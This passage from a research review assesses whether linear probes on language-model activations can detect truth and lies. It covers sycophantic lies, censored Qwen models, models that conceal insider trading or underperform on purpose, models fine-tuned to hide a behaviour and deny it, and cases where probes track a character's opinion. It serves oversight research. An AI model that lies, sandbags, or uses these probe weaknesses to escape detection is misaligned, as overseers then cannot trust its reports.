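| Statements in a conversation, plus forced wrong answers | true or false | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The two deception probes in the table do worse than guessing when the label can't be inferred from the prompt. The score of a third, trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt, barely changes (0.91 and 0.90). So a probe's intended purpose seems to matter less than whether its training data varied the truth of the reply while keeping the prompt the same.

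Von Klinski and colleagues propose the last probe in the table, and its results are encouraging for premise 4. Its training data are easy facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. For some examples, they instructed the model to give the wrong answer, inserted both possible answers, and labelled each by whether it was true. An overseer could do the same without having caught the model lying uninstructed. The probe scored at least 0.90 on both versions of the test for all three models. However, the characters also came from system prompts, so these results cover only instructed lying, and von Klinski and colleagues caution that the probe may fail under other changes.

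### Where general truth directions fail

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far probes carry over from one kind of truth to another. They wrote true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical (the boiling point of water)
- logical (what follows from given premises)
- fictional (who carried the ring in Tolkien's story)
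- ethical (whether a described action is one that people generally accept as right)

On Llama-3.3-70B, a logistic regression probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the others. It also worked on some existing tests of deception, in which the model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms, or lies while playing a role.

Such probes failed on two new datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then asked again after a user claimed expertise and suggested an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. They compared each lie with a case where the same user suggested a different answer and the model kept its original one.

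The second dataset, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, puts true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so the dataset labels true statements as lies. This is an odd label for eliciting knowledge, because a perfect truth probe would rank "Lyon is in France" above "Lyon is in Norway" whatever the user expected, and would therefore score 0. The probes scored 0.55, which becomes 0.45 if we reverse the labels. Both scores are close to guessing, so one sentence of instruction was enough to stop the probes from distinguishing true statements from false ones.

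The truth probes of von Klinski and colleagues held up much better under similar instructions. This may be because they read the reply's final token, whereas Ying and colleagues averaged over all the words in the reply. In a reply like "Lyon is in Norway", most of the words come before anything false.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain. The activations therefore contain a direction that works in every domain, including sycophantic lies, although training the earlier probes had not found it. Ying and colleagues conclude that the activations contain many directions, ranging from some that work in a single domain to some that work in all of them, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture.

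This result supports premise 1 but weakens the case for limited supervision. Ying and colleagues needed labelled examples of sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, the cases where the other probes had failed, to find the general direction. An overseer whose labels all come from truthful answers doesn't have these examples. To fit the expectation-inverted labels, the probe also has to score true statements as lies when the user has asked for lies, so it measures something like honesty towards the user instead of truth.

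An overseer can get some of the missing labels with little effort by stating a false belief about an easy question, seeing whether the model agrees, and labeling the result. This works for kinds of lie she has thought of and can provoke on questions she can check. A probe trained on these labels would still have to work on hard questions, which Ying and colleagues didn't test separately.

Kinds of lie that she hasn't thought of are a greater problem. Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on half of their lie types and tested them on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, and combining more datasets didn't help. These detectors were whole language models fine-tuned to answer whether they had lied, so the result doesn't apply directly to linear probes, but it suggests that a more powerful classifier wouldn't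 solve the problem by itself.

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models, the versions before developers train them to act as assistants. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base models of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat models. Assistant training seems to move sycophantic answers further from other falsehoods. An overseer would be using the chat models, on which the probes do worse.

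Finally, they offer a better way to compare probes than the ordinary cosine, which earlier studies used to argue that truth directions differ between tasks. For two probes a and b, and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in the test data, they compute

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the probes are a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first entry and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that the probes point in nearly opposite directions. The new measure is 0.998, because the second entry hardly varies and both probes therefore give almost the same scores.

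The new measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This supports the view that many apparently different truth directions differ mostly in ways that have no effect. But the measure doesn't help an overseer predict whether her probe will work in a new domain, because she would need labels from that domain to train the probe b.

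### Models trained to censor

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny certain political facts, which makes these models a more natural test than ones altered for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with 90 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refuse, leave out the central facts or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have at least part of the knowledge missing from their other answers.

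Casademunt and colleagues compared the answers with over 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the best methods for eliciting these facts were simple. One was to begin the prompt with questions and truthful answers on other subjects. Another was to present the question as part of a document instead of a conversation and let the model continue the text. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty also worked well. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller Qwen model's answers included 26% of the facts before this fine-tuning and 73% after it. The training examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the model must have learned the additional facts earlier.

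They also tested ways of detecting false answers. In one, they showed the model its own answer as though another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking GPT-4.1-mini. They also tested linear probes that followed the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with instructions in the user's message to give accurate or false information. On the 90 questions, the probe did worse than the first method for Qwen3-32B and about as well for the smaller model.

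The probes' results on the ten questions used for development are less impressive. Their AUROCs were 0.553 for Qwen3-32B and 0.555 for the smaller model. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the first probe caught 50% of the false answers, which sounds much better. But for a classifier whose errors follow the usual pattern,

AUROC ≥ 0.5 + (share of false answers flagged − share of true answers flagged) / 2

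The probe had an AUROC of 0.553 and flagged half of the false answers, so it must also have flagged at least 39% of the true ones. It may have been detecting mainly the political subject. Ten questions are too few to settle this. But Casademunt and colleagues used these questions, among other data, to choose the layer and the wording of the prompts, so the figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

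On this evidence, an overseer of a censored model would do better to question it in an unusual way than to rely on a probe. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, where fine-tuning against deception and prompts that encourage honesty worked best on models made to lie for research. A probe's main advantage is that it takes little compute to run. Casademunt and colleagues didn't try a probe trained on true and false statements, as originally proposed, and such a probe might do better on censored facts than these deception probes did.

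### Strategic deception

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) points out that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on instructed deception but wanted it to catch models that deceive without an explicit instruction. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B plays a trader who conceals insider trading. Others cover deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations and 371 role-play scenarios that give a character a reason to lie. Casademunt and colleagues reproduced the probe and measured an AUROC of 0.963 on the role-play scenarios. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive replies (its recall). They report that both figures match the original results.

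The headline result was higher still, with recall of at least 96% at 1% false positives. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the cut-off should be the value that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the value that 1% of tokens exceed. This gives long replies more weight than short ones, and it evidently made the cut-off too low. With the correct calculation, recall was 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC.

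Cooney and colleagues then tested the same kind of probe on a wider range of lies. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 with about 5,000 trivia answers and 128 system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. They also trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One of them assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. On these models, the median balanced accuracy was 0.52 and the AUROC was 0.75.

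The AUROC shows that the probe could still rank lies above honest replies to some extent, but the threshold set using ordinary replies had become almost useless. If that threshold correctly classified 99% of honest replies, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the probe caught only about one lie in twenty.

The probe was also near chance when Cooney and colleagues produced the gender behaviour with a system prompt alone, so the kind of lie was enough to make it fail even without fine-tuning, which might have altered the model's internal signal for lying. A different probe, which reads the model's reply to the question "did you lie?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version but a median of 0.65 on the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning probably did reduce that probe's accuracy.

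Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception is too varied for a single probe. Their best universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. They found that the choice of instruction in the training pairs accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. An overseer would have to know the type of deception in advance to choose a probe that matches it.

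### Lies about what the model knows

In recent tests, the lies that are hardest to detect are those a model tells about itself. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, includes cases where a user asks a hazardous question and the model claims not to know the answer, although it has answered correctly elsewhere. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard deception probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies for Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer did well at ranking these lies above honest replies, but it flagged none of them at the benchmark's cut-off.

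A high AUROC on these lies can also be misleading. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, so checking whether a reply contains such a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." They had derived their main directions by having the model play deceptive and honest characters. In Llama, these directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions could.

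Al Zami and colleagues had more success with a direction for knowledge. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and inserted the same denial after each one. The difference between the average activations for the two sets separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. This method fits within limited supervision because it needs no examples of lies, only questions that the model is known to be able or unable to answer. However, an overseer would only learn that the model knows something. To find out what it knows, she could ignore the denial, append each possible answer to the question, and compare the scores of a truth probe. They didn't test this.

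Other lies in the benchmark are easier to detect, but the results depend on the layer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one setting in which the model has to convince someone of the opposite of its established self-description. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.84 for logistic regression probes on these lies at two depths. When a model picked a wrong answer because a user had stated a harmful purpose, the AUROCs were 0.64 and 0.31.

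Most of these recall figures use a cut-off based on ordinary conversations, which are easy to tell apart from conversations about fraud or weapons. But an overseer needs to separate lies from honest replies in the same situation. When Al Zami and colleagues set the cut-off to flag 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, the six detectors they compared caught at most 47% of the lies in any model.

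### Which falsehoods the evidence covers

Premise 4 is well supported for instructed lies about ordinary facts, provided that the training data include false answers as well as true ones. A linear probe can apparently detect sycophantic answers too, but only if it is trained on labelled examples of sycophancy. For censorship, the probes tested so far give weak and inconsistent results. Imitation of human error has had little direct testing. The probes of Casademunt and colleagues scored only 0.61 and 0.53 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. However, those probes were trained using instructions to deceive, and a model that repeats a misconception may not be deceiving anyone.

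The evidence that probes can detect strategic deception is narrow, despite the high AUROCs. In the tests where probes did best, the prompt supplied the motive, for example by casting the model as a trader with something to hide, so these tests closely resemble instructed lying. Such lies may be easier to detect in larger models, since Cooney and colleagues found that the balanced accuracy of probes on prompted lies tended to rise with general capability across 31 models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They have no comparable results across models for lies that come from training. Their examples of trained lying came from models they had deliberately taught to lie, and a model that learned to deceive during ordinary training might represent its lies differently.

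## What a probe tracks when truth and other features coincide

Premises 2 to 4 all assume that a probe trained on trusted labels learns to detect truth rather than another feature that fits the labels equally well. There may be several such features, since the true statements in the labelled set may also be the ones that most people believe, that appear most often in print, and that the model would give as answers. These features differ only on unlabelled statements, so the overseer can't find out which one her probe detects by running more checks on the labelled examples. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well.

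All of these alternatives are realistic. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that language models encode as consistency with the majority of their training examples, which is close to what most writers believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists among its limitations that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Bao and colleagues also accept that their probes may not measure truth.

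The model's usual answer is especially hard to separate from truth. In their role-play tests, von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the model didn't answer correctly in its normal role as an assistant. Truth and the assistant's answer therefore agree on all the remaining questions, so the tests can't show whether the successful probe would contradict the assistant when the assistant is wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would. It describes a probe that was fitted to a model's activations in the first turn of a conversation about short factual answers and left unchanged when the user spoke again. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's readings changed with the answer that the model kept.

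### An illustration with two features

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a probe tracks truth and when it tracks a rival feature. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is +a for a true statement and −a for a false one. The second is +b if most people believe the statement and −b if they don't. Each entry also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

If truth and popular belief agree on every trusted example, the true examples average (a, b) and the false ones (−a, −b). The difference-in-means probe therefore points along w = (a, b), apart from its length. A true statement that most people reject has an average activation of (a, −b), so its score is

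w·x = a × a + b × (−b) = a² − b²

A popular falsehood scores b² − a², where a is how strongly the language model encodes truth and b is how strongly it encodes popular belief. The probe ranks the true statement higher only if a is larger than b.

With a = 1 and b = 2, the probe has an AUROC of 0.999 on statements like the trusted ones and 0.03 on statements where popular belief is wrong. A probe that used only the first entry would score 0.92 on both. An overseer who compared the two probes on her trusted examples would therefore choose the wrong one.

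She can improve matters by labelling some statements on which most people are mistaken. Suppose all her labels are correct, but popular belief is wrong on a share e of the labelled examples. The second entry then averages b(1 − 2e) among true statements, and the difference-in-means probe follows truth if

a² > b²(1 − 2e)

With a = 1 and b = 2, e has to exceed 37.5%, so people must be wrong about more than a third of the labelled statements.

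Linear discriminant analysis needs far fewer such examples. This method also starts from the difference between the averages, but it gives less weight to directions along which statements with the same label vary a lot. Once e is above zero, popular belief varies among the true statements, and the variance of the second entry within each class rises from 1 to 1 + 4b²e(1 − e). The probe divides the second weight by this variance, so it follows truth if

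a² > b²(1 − 2e) / (1 + 4b²e(1 − e))

For the same a and b, this requires e to be above about 14%. The table gives the AUROC of both probes on statements where truth and popular belief disagree, assuming unlimited labels.

| Labelled examples on which people are wrong | Difference-in-means | Linear discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.36 |
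| 20% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The second method is no better than the first when the two features agree on every example, because nothing in the data distinguishes the features. In practice, the second method also has to estimate how thousands of entries vary together, which is difficult with few labels.

An overseer should therefore choose many of her labelled statements from subjects where people are commonly mistaken. The ideal share is half, because popular belief then has no correlation with the labels and neither probe relies on it. With a larger share, the probe would start to use popularity as evidence of falsehood. A random sample of easy questions is a poor choice, since people are right about nearly all of them. The results of Armstrong and colleagues are consistent with this, as 50 labels from a dataset of common misconceptions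 raised accuracy on that dataset far more than 50 science labels did.

### Rivals that come from combining features

The rival feature can also be a combination of truth and topic, rather than a belief. Suppose every labelled statement is about geography. Truth then coincides with a feature that is positive for true statements about geography and for false statements about anything else. On any other subject, this feature is the opposite of truth. The combination is an exclusive or (XOR), which is positive when exactly one of two conditions holds. Here the conditions are that the statement is true and that it is not about geography.

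In his 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks reports that linear probes could read even the XOR of whether a prompt contained the word "true" and whether it contained "banana", a combination that a language model would seem to have no use for. A commenter on the post suggests that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and that a probe can detect the difference.

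If combinations were as prominent as the features they combine, probes would rarely transfer to new subjects. Another commenter argues that the basic features are more salient, meaning that activations vary more along them. This is again the condition a > b, now with the combination as the competing feature, and it would explain why transfer often works. The condition can fail for negation. Bürger and colleagues identified a second direction that is in effect a combination of truth and negation, and in early layers it can be stronger than the truth direction.

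### Probes that followed a character's opinion

Without any labels, a probe learns the most salient feature. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) studied contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to give confident and opposite scores to the two versions of a question. They also studied two methods that cluster the differences between the versions.

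They first proved that the loss doesn't distinguish knowledge from other features. Suppose questions are divided into two groups by any rule, such as whether they contain an even or odd number of letters. A probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of each even question, and the reverse for odd ones. Its scores would be perfectly consistent and confident, so it would have the lowest possible loss. Because the loss alone doesn't single out truth, any success of the method depends on which features are prominent and how the search proceeds. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute such a division or that training would find it.

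Their experiments tested which feature the search finds. In one, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the accuracy of all the unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The clustering methods separated the prompts by the added word instead. Contrast-consistent search did so perfectly from many of its random starting points.

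A more realistic version replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, then randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The unsupervised probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

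In a third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a text. Worked examples in the prompt showed that Alice answers correctly unless the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt never included her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting point, gave the wrong answer that Alice would give on texts about companies. The clustering methods mostly still gave the right answer.

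Farquhar and colleagues think that better unsupervised methods will face the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet. A believer of any of these kinds would also accept that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Stricter consistency requirements would therefore rule out probes that track random words, but not probes that track a coherent character's beliefs. The argument is plausible, but the experiments support it less directly than they seem to. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe that appears to follow Alice may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

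Burns responded to this worry by arguing that a model probably contains only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and work out which one is the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because models can represent many features. But some labels might make even a long list manageable. If each new label ruled out half of the remaining candidates, ten labels would reduce 1,000 candidates to about one. Real probes make mistakes, so they would need more labels, and a feature that tracks an imagined expert's opinions would stay on the list if the expert agreed with every label. A commenter on Marks's post who likes linear probes and contrast pairs would also almost always use them with labels.

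### Removing a distracting feature

"Banana" can mislead these methods even though both versions of a question contain it, again because of combined features. Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" version of a prompt scores 10 more than the "negative" version if the prompt contains "Banana", but only 6 more if it contains "Shed". If the two words are equally common, the average difference is 8. Subtracting each version's average vector, as Burns and colleagues do, leaves differences of +2 and −2. A probe along this direction gives opposite scores to the two versions and sorts the questions by the added word.

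Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, remove this effect by normalising each group of similar prompts separately. To form the groups, they average the two activation vectors of each contrast pair, which should cancel the information about the answer but keep that about the added word, and then group similar averages. In the example, normalising subtracts 10 from the "Banana" differences and 6 from the "Shed" differences, so both become zero. The difference between true and false answers remains because it is positive for some pairs in each group and negative for others.

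The table gives accuracies on film reviews for Mistral-7B.

| Method | With random words | With Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| The same, with separate normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| The same, with separate normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Laurito and colleagues also found a weaker distraction effect than the original study did. Only a few of their contrast-consistent probes on Mistral-7B tracked Alice's stated opinion, though the effect was more common on other models. They couldn't reproduce the company experiment on any of the three models they tried.

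Contrastive representation clustering doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what a character in the prompt would know. On a dataset with many common misconceptions, its accuracy was 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with instructions to read each claim literally and avoid myths. Separate normalisation changed neither figure. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.81 with both prompts, so the information was equally available with the plain prompt but less prominent.

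### Testing probes trained on easy labels

The experiments with Alice mainly concern probes trained without labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also tested a probe trained on easy labels, which makes their study more relevant to premises 2 and 3. They trained it on statements about which of two numbers is larger and applied it to much harder tasks. Adding other simple datasets gave similar results in preliminary tests. They also tested contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis (PCA, the basis of contrastive representation clustering), and methods that use only the model's probabilities for words such as "True" and "False".

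The first group of tests added a salient feature other than truth. Llama 3.1 8B received a mathematical word problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and a claim about which solution was better. In some versions, the prompt said that a professor had given the answer found in one of the solutions, chosen at random. This cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its grammatical tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view is the most salient of the three features.

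The next experiment used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with separate labels for political leaning and factual correctness. The two labels are uncorrelated, so a method can't do well on one by detecting the other. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was politically left-wing, every method matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the combinations of PCA probes still matched the leaning labels better. The probe trained on number comparisons failed too.

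This is a serious result for premise 3, but it may overstate how strongly probes tend to track political slant instead of truth. A reader can often recognise a left-wing statement from its wording, but judging whether it is correct may require knowledge of an old budget or voting record. A model with eight billion parameters may not have that knowledge. If it doesn't, no probe could recover it, and the result bears more on premise 1. The result still shows that a probe can give systematic, politically slanted answers when the model has little information about what is true.

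A third dataset consists of comments on news articles. The task was to label whether each comment was sexually explicit, but the labels from nearly all the methods matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, receives these labels in its next prompt, and repeats the process.

### Training sets with hardly any false or malicious examples

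An overseer who wants to detect malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC above 0.75. That probe doesn't use the unlabelled examples, so their imbalance can't affect it. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on Llama 3.1 8B, where contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 with a balanced training set.

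The 0.87 is one of the more impressive cases of transfer from easy labels, since number comparisons have almost nothing in common with malware. The transfer failed on the smaller model, which suggests that the necessary direction depends on scale, although two models are too few to establish that. Part of the 0.87 could reflect the style of the commands, because a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, attributes the poor results of unsupervised methods, even with balanced data, to salient features such as length.

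An unbalanced training set can make truth coincide with the wording of the answer. If every solution in the set is correct, the versions ending in "True" are all true and those ending in "False" are all false. Subtracting each group's average should then remove the difference in truth along with the difference in the final word. As expected, unsupervised probes did much worse when trained only on correct mathematical solutions. The same argument applies to training only on incorrect solutions, but there the probes did as well as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues find this surprising and don't explain it.

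### Combining probes and types of supervision

Canavan and colleagues had two ideas for solving these problems. The first was to combine 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the directions along which contrast pairs vary most, in the hope that some would track truth. They weighted each probe either by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the easy labelled statements. The second was to train a single probe using the contrast-consistent search loss on the hard questions and the labels on the easy ones.

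Neither idea worked reliably. The combinations of PCA probes avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR, but not toxicity on the news comments. Weighting by agreement can fail because many probes may agree on the wrong feature. Weighting by easy labels can't remove a competing feature that fits those labels as well as truth does.

The separate normalisation of Laurito and colleagues didn't noticeably help with the professor's opinion either, perhaps because that cue has no fixed wording. In the film experiment, Alice's opinion was always one of two sentences, which should form clear groups. In the mathematical problems, the professor gives a different number each time, and the model has to compare it with both solutions to tell which one he favours.

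### Questions without a true or false answer

A linear probe gives every statement a score, including statements that are neither true nor false. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high or low scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the value judgements. They measured this by

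relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (m_G − m_P)²]

where G and P are the scores on mathematics and politics, and m_G and m_P are their averages. Suppose half of the mathematical scores are +2 and half are −2. If all the political scores are 0, relative confidence is 100%. If they are also split between +2 and −2, it is 50%.

On Llama 3.1 70B, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics questions, but every unsupervised or easy-trained method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two sets of scores have the same average, the political scores varied at least two thirds as much as the mathematical ones. An extreme score is therefore weak evidence that a question has a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues also report that bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. However, the mixture of subjects is artificial,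 and some methods scored badly because they had learned to tell mathematics from politics, which the formula for relative confidence also penalises.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied statements that are undecided for a different reason, which is that the model can't know anything about them. They invented cities, medicines and words, and wrote statements about them such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They compared these "neither" statements with true and false statements on the same topics in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

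Three kinds of probe trained only on true and false statements could abstain when a score fell outside the usual range for both classes, but they still often classified the "neither" statements confidently as true or false. Probes trained on all three classes did much better. The best design, sAwMIL, also considered every token instead of only the last one, and it transferred best to the other subjects. Considering every token matters because the two-class probes also gave confident scores to words like "the" and "city", which come before the statement has made any claim.

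Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models have a third signal, separate from truth and falsehood, and that truth and falsehood aren't opposite ends of a single line. The first conclusion has reasonable support, although the signal may be a response to unfamiliar names, in which case a true claim about a newly discovered compound could also produce it. The second conclusion is less certain, because adding a third class is enough to make the truth and falsehood directions look less than opposite. If the three classes lay at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the directions separating true statements from the rest and false statements from the rest would have a cosine of −0.5 instead of −1.

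They also point out that labels record what people know, which may differ from what the model knows. A map shows that Bissau isn't in Congo, but a model that has never come across Bissau has no information about it. Training on such examples may teach a probe to detect something other than the model's knowledge. An overseer can reduce this problem by labelling facts that the model gets right when it has no reason to lie, and by adding invented names as a third class, which takes little effort. But with the first remedy, truth and the model's usual answer coincide on all her labels.

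### Favouring truth over the rivals that are present

Underdetermination affects anything that learns from examples, because some feature will always fit the available data and fail elsewhere. If that alone were a decisive objection to probes, it would also count against nearly all machine learning. An overseer only needs her probe to give truth more weight than the rival features that differ from it on the questions she cares about. In the two-feature illustration, the number of other features that fit the labels doesn't matter if the model encodes all of them weakly.

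Several results suggest that this condition can hold. Mallen and colleagues' middle-layer probes mostly followed the truth in Bob's prompts, although the model's upcoming output had matched the probes' training labels almost as well as the truth had. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a direction that separates falsehoods people believed in an earlier era from falsehoods they didn't. This direction is nearly orthogonal to the truth direction. Estimation error can also make directions look orthogonal, but the result is still some evidence that models represent truth and past belief separately.

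The labelled probes in the experiments with Alice also did well. Farquhar and colleagues report that logistic regression worked in all their experiments, and the tables of Laurito and colleagues show the same. However, Alice's stated opinion was random, so it was wrong on about half of the labelled examples, an advantage that an overseer may lack. This is the most favourable case in the illustration, where the rival is uncorrelated with the labels. The number-comparison probe of Canavan and colleagues lacked this advantage because no professor appeared in its training data, so it is a better guide to what happens with a rival that the labels don't cover.

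An overseer can often create this advantage. She can take easy questions whose answers she knows and attach a professor's opinion that is right half the time, which requires no new factual labels. Von Klinski and colleagues successfully took a similar step by adding instructed wrong answers to their training data. For popular misconceptions, she needs real examples, but people have already collected many. She should keep some of them out of training and use them to choose a layer at which the probe scores the truth above the misconception, since the strength of the competing features varies by layer.

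The labeler's own beliefs are harder to separate from truth than other people's. She can include a medical question that she knows most people get wrong, but she can't deliberately include one that she gets wrong herself, because recognizing the error would change her belief. Her labels record what she believes, so the two agree however carefully she chooses the examples. As a partial substitute, specialists could label questions that mislead novices, and researchers could check whether the probe's outputs match those labels. This would test whether the probe tracks truth over the beliefs of less informed people, but not over those of the best informed.

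A probe is more likely to track an overseer's beliefs instead of the truth if the model represents those beliefs strongly. Predicting ordinary text encourages a model to represent the beliefs of large groups more than those of one overseer. Training on human ratings changes this, because it rewards the model for anticipating what its raters will accept. If the same people also label the probe's examples, their labels can't distinguish what is true from what they believe, so their beliefs become the feature most likely to compete with truth.

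## What tests with known answers can show

Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on answers that someone can check. Premise 5 is that success on those answers is good evidence of success on answers that nobody can check, which are the ones an overseer wants to use the probe on.

### The inference from test to use

Spelled out, the reasoning from a good test result to a decision to rely on the probe goes as follows.

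1. On the test questions, the probe scores true answers above false ones.
2. The target questions, meaning those the overseer wants to use the probe on, resemble the test questions in everything that affects the probe.
3. The model represents the truth of both kinds of answer in the same way.
4. No rival feature agrees with truth on the test questions and separates from it on the target questions.

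Conclusion: the probe also works on the target questions.

An experiment establishes only step 1. The resemblance between test questions and target questions in step 2 is never complete, because people have answered the test questions and often written about them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) points out that no text written by people pairs a question with an answer that required more than human understanding. A model could therefore have learned a feature like "what a well-informed person would write", which matches the truth on every test question but may be wrong on the target questions.

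Even if the model handles both kinds of question equally well, the test score may not carry over as a number. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the precision of the combined evidence. On noisier data, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the most that any method could have explained from the data also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the simplest inputs alone explained 0.01 and 0.09. As a share of what was left to explain, the probe recovered

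(0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 before the change and (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after it.

The representation was as good as before, although the raw score had dropped by more than a third. An overseer can't make this correction for her target questions, because she would need to know their answers to estimate the upper limit.

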